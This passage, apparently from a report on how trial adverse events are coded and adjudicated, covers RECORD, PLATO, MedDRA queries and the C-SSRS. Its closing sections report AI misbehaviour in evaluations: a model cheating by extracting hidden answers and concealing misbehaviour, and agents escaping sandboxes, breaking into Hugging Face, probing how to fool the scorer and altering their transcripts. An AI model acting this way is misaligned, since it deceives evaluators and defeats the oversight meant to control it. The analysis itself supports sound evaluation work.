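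The recheck largely upheld the original result, but it could not fix the trial's weaknesses. The reviewers thought only 45.5% of the deaths had enough information, compared with 78.1% of the heart attacks and 94.3% of the strokes. They added just 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, partly because many research sites had disbanded. If a trial doctor who knew which treatment a patient was receiving did not report a heart attack, no later committee could find it. The range for heart attacks, 0.80 to 1.59, still allowed for an increase of more than half.

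GSK funded the review, and members of the original trial's steering committee helped write the article. But the Duke group had finished its classification and presented the results before the two sides met to discuss their differences, and neither changed a decision afterwards. GSK posted the report on its trial registry without publicity and, according to NEJM (2013), said it does not usually publicise such postings. FDA documents mostly supported the review, according to NEJM CardioExchange. The agency's advisers then recommended easing the restrictions on Avandia (Managed Healthcare Executive, *FDA advisers recommend easing Avandia restrictions*).

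### Heart attacks added to one group

Kenneth Mahaffey, who led the review of RECORD, had also co-chaired the adjudication committee for PLATO, a trial in which critics claim adjudication did change the result. AstraZeneca ran PLATO to compare its anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with an older one, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with a heart attack or threatened heart attack. After a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel had died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke. These events were the trial's main measure of benefit, so any that the committee added to the clopidogrel group made ticagrelor look better.

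*Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), an investigation for the *BMJ*, gives the counts before and after adjudication from FDA records. The trial doctors had reported heart attacks in 504 patients on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel. The adjudication committee, whose 51 members were not supposed to know which drug each patient was on, raised the clopidogrel count to 593 and left the ticagrelor count at 504.

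The committee may still have changed individual diagnoses in the ticagrelor group, adding some heart attacks and rejecting as many others. The shift also doesn't prove bias. If trial doctors make random mistakes, these dilute a real difference, and an accurate committee should restore it. But the mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole shift. Suppose the committee was always right and the doctors had the same error rates in two groups of equal size. To turn 504 and 593 true cases into 504 and 548 reported ones, the doctors would have had to miss about half of the real heart attacks and report about 255 false ones in each group. Chance could account for part of the shift, so the actual error rates may have been lower.

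Doshi also examined 20 deaths where the committee had a major, unresolved disagreement about the cause. Seventeen of these patients had been taking clopidogrel and three ticagrelor. If such cases were equally likely in both groups, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. More patients died on clopidogrel, which makes the split somewhat less surprising. In six of the 20 cases, the final cause of death changed whether the patient counted towards the main result, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor. Doshi thinks the imbalance raises the possibility that somebody knew which drug each patient was taking.

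Some of the records may have been wrong before they reached the committee. A Canadian professor who had obtained trial documents told Doshi about a patient whose death was "clearly a vascular death". In the database that AstraZeneca gave the FDA, the trial doctors had supposedly attributed it to cancer. The article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* also left out 45 deaths that the company discovered after patients had withdrawn their consent. The journal did not dispute the omission but was unsure whether to correct it after 15 years.

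The fullest analysis of the committee's decisions, *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025), comes from the trial's most persistent critics. It used a database of 10,704 events that the FDA released after a lawsuit. The committee and the trial doctors agreed on only about half of these events. The disagreements were almost balanced, with 2,706 in favour of ticagrelor and 2,535 in favour of clopidogrel. But among the 1,878 events in the trial's main result, the committee changed 211 diagnoses, 139 in favour of ticagrelor and 72 in favour of clopidogrel. Serebruany and colleagues also cite FDA reviews in which the hazard ratio based on the trial doctors' diagnoses was 0.92, with a p-value of 0.095. With the committee's diagnoses, it was 0.84 and highly significant.

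The paper has serious faults. It claims that chance would produce this imbalance once in about 485 trillion trials, but the coin-toss calculation for 139 against 72 gives roughly one in 200,000. Clopidogrel patients also had 54% of the 1,878 events, so the committee had more of their events to upgrade, and allowing for this raises the probability to about one in 1,500. Two of the paper's confidence intervals do not contain their estimates, which is impossible for intervals of this kind. The 1,878 events also appear to be only those that counted in the end, so the comparison leaves out diagnoses that the committee rejected.

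The critics also have a stake in the dispute. Victor Serebruany sued AstraZeneca on the government's behalf in 2012 under a whistleblower law, and his own company paid for the 2025 analysis. His co-author Thomas Marciniak had reviewed ticagrelor for the FDA and advised against approving it. The critics admit that they have no proof that the committee knew which treatment each patient received, and that many disagreements arose because trial doctors did not fully understand PLATO's new bleeding scale or its rules for heart attacks diagnosed from enzymes. Such misunderstandings make the high error rates in the calculation above less far-fetched.

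AstraZeneca told Doshi it had "nothing to add" and referred him to its statement from 2014, when the US Department of Justice closed an investigation into the trial. A spokesperson for the department said the allegations lacked sufficient merit. PLATO's leaders have accused their critics of choosing evidence selectively, but neither they nor the heads of the adjudication committee answered Doshi's questions about the new findings.

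Adjudication cannot explain everything odd about PLATO. In the United States, patients on ticagrelor had a 27% higher risk than those on clopidogrel, the reverse of the overall result. Yet the committee's disagreements with American doctors were split much as they were elsewhere, 259 in favour of ticagrelor and 234 in favour of clopidogrel. The published trial also had fewer deaths from any cause on ticagrelor, and a committee that only decides why a patient died cannot change that total. The 45 missing deaths could change it, although Doshi's article does not report how they were divided between the groups.

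Watanabe, Aikawa and colleagues (2025) report in *Ticagrelor Paradox* that later studies have failed to replicate ticagrelor's advantage. That fits the suspicion that PLATO overstated the benefit, but there may be another explanation. Eric Bates, a co-author of the American guidelines that recommend the drug, told Doshi that he saw no reason to challenge PLATO. He thinks better care has since reduced the risk for all such patients, leaving less for ticagrelor to prevent. A second *BMJ* investigation in 2025 concerned laboratory studies of platelets, according to BMJ Group, so it does not help settle how the committee classified heart attacks.

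The classification clearly mattered in PLATO, since the result was significant with only one of the two sets of labels. It is still unclear which set was more accurate. An independent committee could find out by reclassifying the events, as the Duke group did for RECORD, using the original hospital records and without knowing the treatments or earlier decisions.

### Why these cases cannot give a frequency

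The antidepressant reports contain both relabelling ("worsening depression") and lumping ("emotional lability"). ADVANTAGE shows how the stated cause of a single death can affect a small count. In RECORD, the committees treated missing information differently, which added many deaths to both groups but hardly changed the comparison. In PLATO, the errors may have differed between groups, but the evidence does not yet rule out an honest correction.

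We can't tell from these trials how often a sponsor's labels mislead, because the trials became known only when somebody had a reason to look. Patients sued Merck, the FDA doubted RECORD, and a critic spent years in dispute with AstraZeneca. Lawyers mostly sue over drugs with large sales and suspected harms, and the documents they make public tend to be the ones that help their case. Hardly anyone demands the emails from a trial whose events were easy to classify. If we counted only disputed trials, we would therefore overestimate how common misleading labels are.

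Some trials whose coding was never disputed were probably coded badly too. A successful relabelling leaves a table that looks normal, and it may never lead to a lawsuit. The woman's death in ADVANTAGE became a public issue only after Merck had withdrawn the drug and lawsuits had exposed the company's emails.

The antidepressant study comes closest to showing how often events are mislabelled. It found misleading labels on 59 of 125 suicidal events. That figure covers only five drugs, one kind of harm and reports that regulators agreed to release, and many of the trials used dictionaries that sponsors have since abandoned. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to draw trials at random, including those nobody has complained about, and have independent doctors reclassify the events from the original records without knowing which treatment each patient received.

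## Which safeguards work against misleading coding?

The simplest safeguard is to keep the coders' terms but count together events whose terms mean nearly the same thing. This doesn't help when a term is wrong. In that case, somebody has to review the event without knowing which treatment the patient received, ask patients about the harm directly, or go back to the doctor's own words.

### Counting related terms together

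MedDRA comes with lists of related terms called standardised MedDRA queries, which date from the early 2000s (Chang, Mahmood and colleagues, 2017, *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses*). An analyst who runs one of these queries finds every patient with any term on the list, even if the terms belong to different system organ classes. The FDA's Office of New Drugs drew up 104 lists of its own, called Custom Medical Queries, for reviewing drugs before approval.

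Proestel and colleagues describe how the office made the lists. Staff used software to find the reactions mentioned most often in more than 38,000 drug labels, and asked the agency's review divisions what else they needed. For each list, three reviewers separately sorted terms from over 5,000 trials into a narrow and a broad group. A narrow term makes it very likely that the patient had the condition. Aortic rupture, for example, is a narrow term for haemorrhage, although it doesn't mention bleeding. A broad term only suggests the condition. The broad terms for depression range from Crying and Apathy to Suicide attempt.

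Proestel and colleagues tested the lists on 459 phase 3 trials, the late-stage trials that approval is usually based on. They looked at drugs whose labels already mentioned the reaction in question. A list passed if the reaction was more common among patients on those drugs than among controls (a risk ratio above 1). The pass rate was 93% for the narrow lists and 94% for the broad ones.

This test was easy to pass, because a ratio of 1.01 was enough and a list of terms unrelated to the drug would pass about half the time by chance. The lists were also more likely to pass because labels tend to mention a reaction when trials like these have shown an excess of it. Proestel and colleagues did not measure how often the lists raise false alarms, and they left the comparison with single preferred terms to future work. The results show that the lists seldom hide a known harm, but it is still unknown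 whether they reveal harms that an ordinary table would miss.

The FDA uses these groups of terms anyway, which is sensible because they take little effort to use once they exist. The FDA's *Good Review Practices* (2025), a manual for its staff, applies the whole set to every application for a new molecule. Companies don't have to use the set in their own analyses. Reviewers who find a difference must look at the individual terms to see what explains it.

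### Low blood sugar under two names

In a hypothetical trial with 400 patients in each group, the drug sometimes lowers blood sugar too much. Some doctors record this as "hypoglycaemia" and others as "low glucose", which the coders enter as "Blood glucose decreased". No patient has both terms. The p-values come from the same chi-square test as before.

| Terms counted | Drug | Placebo | Ratio | p |
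|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoglycaemia | 11 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.07 |
| Blood glucose decreased | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| Both | 18 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| Both, plus dizziness, sweating and tremor | 78 | 66 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

Combining the two terms reveals a harm that neither row shows clearly on its own. Adding dizziness, sweating and shaking to the list, as in the last row, hides it again. A company could claim it was being thorough, since low blood sugar can cause these symptoms. But if another 60 patients in each group have one of them for some other reason, the 12 extra cases on the drug no longer stand out.

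The FDA's rule against diluted lists is to leave out any term that is neither a necessary part of the condition nor reasonably specific to it, so Nausea is not on the list for migraine. Dizziness should be left off the list for low blood sugar for the same reason. Companies that write their own lists don't have to follow this rule, and the FDA's reviewers can adjust the agency's lists. A reader can detect a diluted list only if the company prints the terms on it and the count for each.

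For four harms, low blood sugar among them, the FDA also has rules that combine terms with laboratory results and timing. Jeng, in *Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries (OCMQs) for Safety Signal Detection*, a set of slides from 2026, gives the rules for muscle injury. A patient counts if any of these is true:

- The patient has a narrow term for muscle injury.
- The urine contains too much myoglobin, a muscle protein.
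- The blood level of creatine phosphokinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, is more than five times the upper limit of normal, unless it was already raised at the start or the test pattern points to the heart.
- Muscle pain, muscle weakness and either dark urine or a report of myoglobin in the urine all begin within seven days of each other.

The last rule regroups the symptoms of a syndrome that coders had to enter separately. Three of the four sets of rules passed the test in the 459 trials. The blood and urine tests don't depend on anyone's choice of words, but there is no blood test for a suicide attempt.

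The lists also go out of date. The FDA released the current version, 4.1, in April 2026, when MedDRA had already reached version 29.0. But according to the FDA's *Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries (OCMQs)*, it covers only terms from MedDRA 27.0 or earlier. If a sponsor codes an event with a term added in the two years between those MedDRA versions, a search using the list will miss it.

A more basic weakness is that a list can find events only by the terms that coders chose. Most of the suicidal events in Study 329 were coded as "emotional lability", so a self-harm list without that term would miss them. Adding the term would also bring in teenagers who were only moody.

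### Software that groups terms by meaning

ClinBAY, a company in Cyprus, wants to replace some of the manual work with software. Its SafeTerm program represents each MedDRA term as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that terms with similar meanings get similar vectors. It compares two terms by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (**v**₁ · **v**₂) ÷ (|**v**₁| × |**v**₂|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common. A user enters a condition, and the program returns the terms that score above a chosen cut-off.

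*Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* reports that, for low blood sugar, the program found 15 of the 21 valid preferred terms on the FDA's list and added eight others. For self-harm, it found 11 of the FDA's 17 terms and added five others. These were two of its better results, and in each case the researchers picked the cut-off that best matched the FDA's list. A user without such a list would have to guess which cut-off to use.

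The averages over all 104 lists show the trade-off:

| Cut-off | Share of the FDA's terms found | Share of proposed terms that are on the FDA's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 84% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 49% |

ClinBAY's researchers recommend starting with the program set at 0.60 and having an expert review the results. At that setting, the expert would reject about eight terms for each one kept. The researchers suggest that two experts would differ about as much as the program differs from the FDA, but they give no data on this. The program may help an expert avoid missing a term, but it can't yet write the list on its own.

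The company has also tried deriving the groups from a trial's own results. Vandenhende and colleagues applied their 2025 method to three trials, including the gene therapy trial with the scattered liver terms. In a narcolepsy trial of a stimulant, the software put 12 of the 18 terms, such as anxiety, insomnia and a faster heartbeat, into one group, and these events became more common as the dose rose. Doctors would expect this from a stimulant, so the software again found something already known.

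With their way of combining terms, an irrelevant term can dilute a real harm even more than it would in a plain count, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. They compute the ratio of observed to expected events for each term, then average the ratios within a group. Each term's weight is its number of events (plus a small constant) divided by the square of its ratio. If two terms have the same number of events and ratios of 2 and 1, the second gets four times the weight of the first, and the average is 1.2 instead of the unweighted 1.5.

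The 2026 version, SHIELD, links terms by how much they differ between the treatment groups as well as by meaning:

link between terms *i* and *j* = *z*ᵢ × *z*ⱼ × similarity

Here *z* is a cautious estimate of how unevenly a term's events fall across the trial groups. Splitting makes each term's count small, which makes *z* small, and multiplying two small values of *z* gives a weak link. The method may therefore be least sensitive to splitting, the problem it is meant to solve. It also favours terms that already differ between the trial groups, so chance differences could produce a convincing group of terms. Vandenhende and colleagues illustrate the method only with the gene therapy trial mentioned earlier, and say that it needs testing on many more trials.

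### Rereading events without knowing the treatment

If the coder's term is wrong, somebody has to read the case again, and an adjudication committee can do this blind. Most committees see only the events that somebody has already flagged, so they are better at removing false events than at finding missed ones. (The FDA's wider search in 2004 was an exception.)

It is unclear how often adjudication changes a trial's result. The second committee hardly changed the main result of RECORD, whereas according to the critics' figures, adjudication made PLATO's result significant. Both trials were disputed and may not be typical. A sponsor could publish the result twice, once with the site doctors' labels and once with the committee's, so that readers could see whether the conclusion depended on the committee.

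Committees are most useful in open-label trials, where the site doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. *Suicidal Ideations and Behaviors*, a set of slides by Yaseen, an FDA physician giving his personal views, describes a trial that compared clozapine with another antipsychotic, olanzapine, in 956 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder who were at risk of suicide. A board of blinded experts decided whether each reported event was a significant suicide attempt or a hospital admission for imminent suicide risk. A blinded psychiatrist also rated how suicidal the patients were.

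The board could check why a doctor had admitted a patient, but not whether the doctor would have admitted the same patient if they had been taking the other drug. If doctors trusted clozapine more, they might have sent fewer patients taking it to hospital, and every admission the board saw would still have been genuine. The psychiatrist's ratings were better protection against this because they didn't depend on a decision by the treating doctor.

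Blinded experts also need enough information. David Sheehan, a psychiatrist who rated events for the FDA's later review of antidepressants in adults, remembers many accidents among depressed patients. Sheehan, Giddens and Sheehan (2014) describe a typical one, in which a patient crashed into a tree while skiing and was badly hurt. An expert given only that description can't tell whether it was a suicide attempt, even if the FDA has hidden the name of the drug.

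### Asking every patient

One safeguard is to ask patients directly. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is an interview with the same questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour for every patient at every visit. The FDA's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), a draft guidance for companies, recommended this approach and named the C-SSRS as an acceptable way to do it.

At the first visit the interviewer asks about the patient's whole life, and at later visits about what has happened since. The interviewer records the answers directly in 11 categories. Five are levels of suicidal thinking, from a wish to be dead to a plan that the patient means to carry out, and five are kinds of suicidal behaviour, from preparations such as buying pills to suicide itself. The last is self-injury without suicidal intent. The interviewer should also consult relatives, hospital records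 and other sources before completing the form. The opening questions take a minute or two if the patient answers no, and the full interview usually takes less than ten minutes.

The interviewer would have asked the girl in the invented example whether she wanted to die when she took the tablets. How her case was coded in the table would then have depended much less on a busy doctor's summary of the quarrel.

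The FDA wanted such questions in nearly all trials of psychiatric drugs, epilepsy drugs and other neurological drugs that act on the brain. It also wanted them in trials of drugs similar to those that had already raised concern, such as isotretinoin (for acne) and treatments for smoking and obesity. It considered extending the advice to essentially every new drug but decided against it.

In the draft, the FDA also saw no further need for narratives or blinded experts, since the interviewer classifies the event during the interview. This saves a lot of work, and an interviewer who can ask follow-up questions knows more than an expert who reads a one-line narrative. But an interviewer who guesses the treatment from its side effects could influence both the answers and the category, and nobody else would classify the event independently. A company could combine both methods by having blinded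 raters classify a sample of the interviews.

Fourteen years later, in July 2026, the FDA's website still had the guidance as a draft marked "Not for implementation". Even a final version would not bind companies, but the draft has had plenty of influence. Sheehan and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the agency's endorsement had helped establish the C-SSRS in drug trials, in some states' schools and prisons, and in the US military.

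### What the questions found

Asking directly can change the numbers enormously. Yaseen, in *Including People with Suicidal Ideations and Behaviors in CNS Clinical Trials*, shows a table by an FDA colleague that compares the C-SSRS with ordinary adverse event reports in antidepressant trials. These are the figures for new suicidal thoughts in trials of vortioxetine:

| Method | Vortioxetine (1,169) | Placebo (721) |
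|---|---|---|
| C-SSRS interview | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Adverse event reports | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The interview identified about fifty times as many patients as the reports did. The gap varies between drugs, and in the levomilnacipran trials the two methods gave similar rates for patients on the drug (26.1% and 24.1%). Some of the table must also be wrong, because it gives a rate of 0.14% for a placebo group of 233 patients, in which a single patient would be 0.43%.

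Neither method found an excess on vortioxetine. Psychiatric Times' *Relationship Between Antidepressant Initiation and Suicide Risk* criticises the FDA for basing its warning on spontaneous reports, and argues that systematic questioning generally gives a more accurate rate.

It probably gives a better rate of suicidal thoughts, but not always a better comparison between drug and placebo. In the vortioxetine trials, the difference between drug and placebo was −0.6 percentage points. Treating the trials as one large trial gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3.9 to 2.7, which cannot rule out an excess as large as the 2.5 points in GSK's paediatric paroxetine trials. A small increase is hard to detect when one in six or seven patients on placebo has suicidal thoughts. The 15% also combines passing wishes not to wake up with detailed plans.

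Suicidal behaviour has a much lower background rate, but the interviews found it in only about three patients on vortioxetine and one on placebo. The FDA expects future analyses to consider thoughts and behaviour separately. In his earlier slides, Yaseen asks companies for the "finest grain possible", so that analysts can group the events in several ways. This is good advice for any kind of adverse event, because analysts can't split a coarse category into finer ones.

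### Do the fixed definitions fit?

Sheehan and colleagues criticise the FDA's categories as incomplete and ambiguous. For example, the FDA assumes that a suicide plan implies intent, so it has no category for a patient who has a plan but does not currently intend to carry it out. Sheehan and colleagues reply that some people make detailed plans years ahead. They cite one woman who recorded every suicidal episode for nine months. Of her 21,210 episodes, 4,256 (20%) did not fit any of the FDA's categories, and these made up about 60% of the total time she spent in suicidal episodes.

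One patient's diary is weak evidence about patients in general. The article also reports a study in which other scales detected combinations of thoughts, method, intent and plan that the C-SSRS had no category for, in 67% to 80% of the subjects. But those scales were designed to record every combination, so the comparison was bound to favour them. The article discloses that Sheehan owns the copyright to one of them. The missing categories also matter less than they seem to for a trial's safety table, because a patient whose exact combination is missing will usually still count as having suicidal thoughts, though perhaps at the wrong level.

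Their complaints about wording are more damaging, because the wording could lead two interviewers to classify the same patient differently. The category for preparations refers to "imminent" suicidal behaviour without saying whether that means within a week or a year. To record an "interrupted attempt", the interviewer must know that the patient would have gone ahead if nobody had stepped in. A suicide attempt must be potentially self-injurious. Sheehan and colleagues imagine a small boy who has just seen *Snow White* and eats an apple that his brother says is poisoned, believing he will sleep forever. Under the FDA's definition, this isn't a suicide attempt because an apple is harmless.

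The FDA cites a study that supports the scale. In three multisite trials, the C-SSRS had high sensitivity and specificity for suicidal behaviour when researchers compared it with another instrument and an independent board of experts. Posner, who had led the Columbia team in 2004, was the study's first author, so both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. Ambiguous definitions should at least affect drug and placebo equally while the trial is blind, and so add noise more than bias.

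The FDA's draft has a more serious gap in timing. It calls for the interview at all planned visits, but suggests continuing after the last dose only for certain drugs, such as those that stay in the body for a long time. If the interviews stop on the last day of treatment, a trial will miss events like those that occurred after treatment ended in Study 329.

### Access to the doctor's own words

Regulators can see much more than anyone else. The FDA receives data on individual patients, so its reviewers can count a patient recorded under two related terms only once and can combine the terms with laboratory results. If something looks odd, they can ask the company for more information.

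Outsiders often have only ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register where American law requires many sponsors to post summary results. The register gives the number of patients with each coded term, but not the doctors' words, and lists serious and other events separately. Vandenhende and colleagues worked from these counts. In the invented trial, such a table would show 11 patients on the drug with Hypoglycaemia and seven with Blood glucose decreased, but not whether any patient had both. The number of patients with low blood sugar could therefore be from 11 to 18 on the drug and from four to six on placebo, and the drug-to-placebo ratio could be from 1.8 to 4.5.

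Clinical study reports are better than published papers but often incomplete, as Sharma and colleagues found in the antidepressant trials they studied. Case report forms are better still, but much harder to use. In the reanalysis of Study 329, reviewing them took roughly 11 hours per patient, although most of the recoding needed only the doctors' verbatim terms.

A list of verbatim terms next to the preferred terms would give outsiders most of what they need to check the coding, for a small part of the work. GSK's old narratives already had this layout. Companies would have to remove details that might identify patients and give each patient a code number, so that readers could count people instead of events. Whoever recodes the list should still do so blind, because critics with access to the records can also be biased.

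### Which safeguard reaches which problem

| Problem | What can help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one harm over several terms | Term groupings | Whoever writes the list can dilute it |
| A related event in another system organ class | Term groupings | The list must include the term |
| A grave event under a broad or mild term | Verbatim terms, blinded adjudication | Someone must pass on the original wording |
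| A drug harm recorded as illness or accident | Direct questions, blinded adjudication | The committee must also receive innocent-looking events |
| A serious event recorded as not serious | Case report forms | Few outsiders can get them |
| A known harm that patients don't volunteer | Direct questions | Patients may deny it or leave the trial |
| An unexpected harm that nobody writes down | None of these | There is no record to check |

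The last problem is the hardest because a company can't write a question about a harm that nobody has thought of. Before patients began to describe what felt like electric shocks in the head, no questionnaire would have included them. If a patient kept quiet about the shocks, or the doctor thought them too odd to mention, there would have been no record to group, adjudicate or reread.

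## Who decides what counts as a dangerous finding in tests of AI models?

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs that a model will break rules or deceive people. Unlike drug trials, which may miss symptoms that patients never mention, these tests can record nearly everything a model does, often including the reasoning it writes out beforehand. Somebody must still decide whether a line in that record shows a clever solution, cheating, a fault in the test or a warning sign. That person usually works for the developer or needs the developer's permission to see the record.

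### Three scores from one set of tests

In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model (METR, 2026). It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model runs. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

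The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can count the run as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails the other three. The table shows its success rate under each rule, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

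| Treatment of cheating runs | Invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours | none given |

In the example, the same ten runs can put the model's horizon below, at or above 16 hours, depending on how they are labelled. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest and far above the lowest one's confidence interval. That interval accounts for chance but not for different ways of labelling the runs. The upper limit in the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

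None of the three rules for scoring runs with cheating is obviously right. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill it did not show, although finding a hidden answer takes a skill that matters for security. A model probably cheats most on tasks it can't otherwise solve, so discarding the runs removes mostly failures and raises the model's score. Discarding them also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

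METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR's own test contributed little to these conclusions, which may well be correct.

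The cheating also counted as evidence about how the model tends to behave. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the company had caught and reported them, since its monitoring would probably catch worse things too. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to evade detection. That worry is reasonable, and it means that a falling count of incidents cannot by itself show that models are getting safer. Somebody would have to test the monitoring separately, for instance by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch.

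OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Under an informal understanding, they checked only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Thresholds that need judgement

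OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework and also decides whether a model has reached it. In version 2, which METR applied, a model qualifies if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it speeds up progress to about five times the 2024 pace for several months. The second condition is at least partly a matter of timing, but the first depends on what one thinks a scientist does. A model might write code better than any person and still choose poor experiments, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that counts as superhuman.

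Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies its own thresholds in the risk reports it publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion there. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

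METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the next report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, just as a patient's event can be serious without being severe. An early warning threshold is useful only if models can cross it while the risk is still low, so a reader who learns only that the risk is low will not know that the models may have crossed it.

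Outsiders can't easily check such a judgement. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The public is in a similar position to someone who can read a drug trial's safety table but not the doctors' own descriptions of the adverse events, although METR does describe what kinds of evidence are missing.

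### Claude as a rater

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

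Anthropic used its own models as raters, and they had to classify each piece of work by reading Slack messages and other internal documents. If an engineer sends a one-paragraph request for a new test, Claude writes it, and the engineer corrects it twice, one rater might call this close direction and another supervision.

AI judges can rate other models' work too highly. When the Center for AI Safety had models do freelance jobs, AI judges rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, though they ranked the models correctly, according to The Decoder. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives as one reason that GPT-5.5 had faked an attractive picture of a building, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice. However, those judges were assessing the quality of finished work, which is a different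 task from deciding who led it.

Under the misclassification formula, if 20% of the work were truly at AL4 and the raters classified 90% of the cases correctly on each side of the line, they would report 26%. But with the same error rate, they would have reported at least 10% in February, when they reported less than 1%. A constant error rate therefore can't explain most of the rise. For errors to explain it, they would have to have become more common, perhaps because more cases were borderline by August.

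One of Anthropic's other labelling rules made the company look worse by lowering its reported share of safety work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

The company also relies on automatic labels to monitor its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Mint reports that one system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to a human. Software therefore selects the roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts that a person sees.

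### An outage, then a security incident, then misalignment

In July 2026, during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The label for the agents' conduct changed several times.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had already overloaded an internal system on 4 July. Staff treated this first as an outage and then as a security incident. They repaired the system and resumed the tests when they could have been asking why the agents were overloading it. In late May, one team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July problem did not know what those observations meant.

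On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". The company said that the models had not acted with malicious intent and were only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, by 26 August the company was calling the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot", and had concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

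The later labels made OpenAI look worse, so this was hardly a cover-up, but the relabelling took weeks.

### Two accounts of the same agents

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

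| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What were the agents mainly after? | Solutions to their tasks | Information on how to fool the program that scored them |
| Did they know it was out of bounds? | Some had doubts and continued, and some refused | They recognised it as out of scope and unethical, and over 90% of 533 agents joined in |
| Did they try to hide what they did? | Not among the four patterns of misalignment it lists | At least 20% were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, and about 7% did so in small tests |

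The accounts agree on most of the facts. OpenAI also describes agents that already had the answer but kept going because they expected the scorer to reject it. But OpenAI says a main reason for the behavior was looking up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents focused more on how the scorer worked than on stealing answers. The second explanation sounds more serious, and a developer might respond to it differently.

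The figure of 20% also depends on a definition. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier that seems to have applied the criterion narrowly, and they expect it undercounted. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, and came to about 50%. In every case the researchers saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

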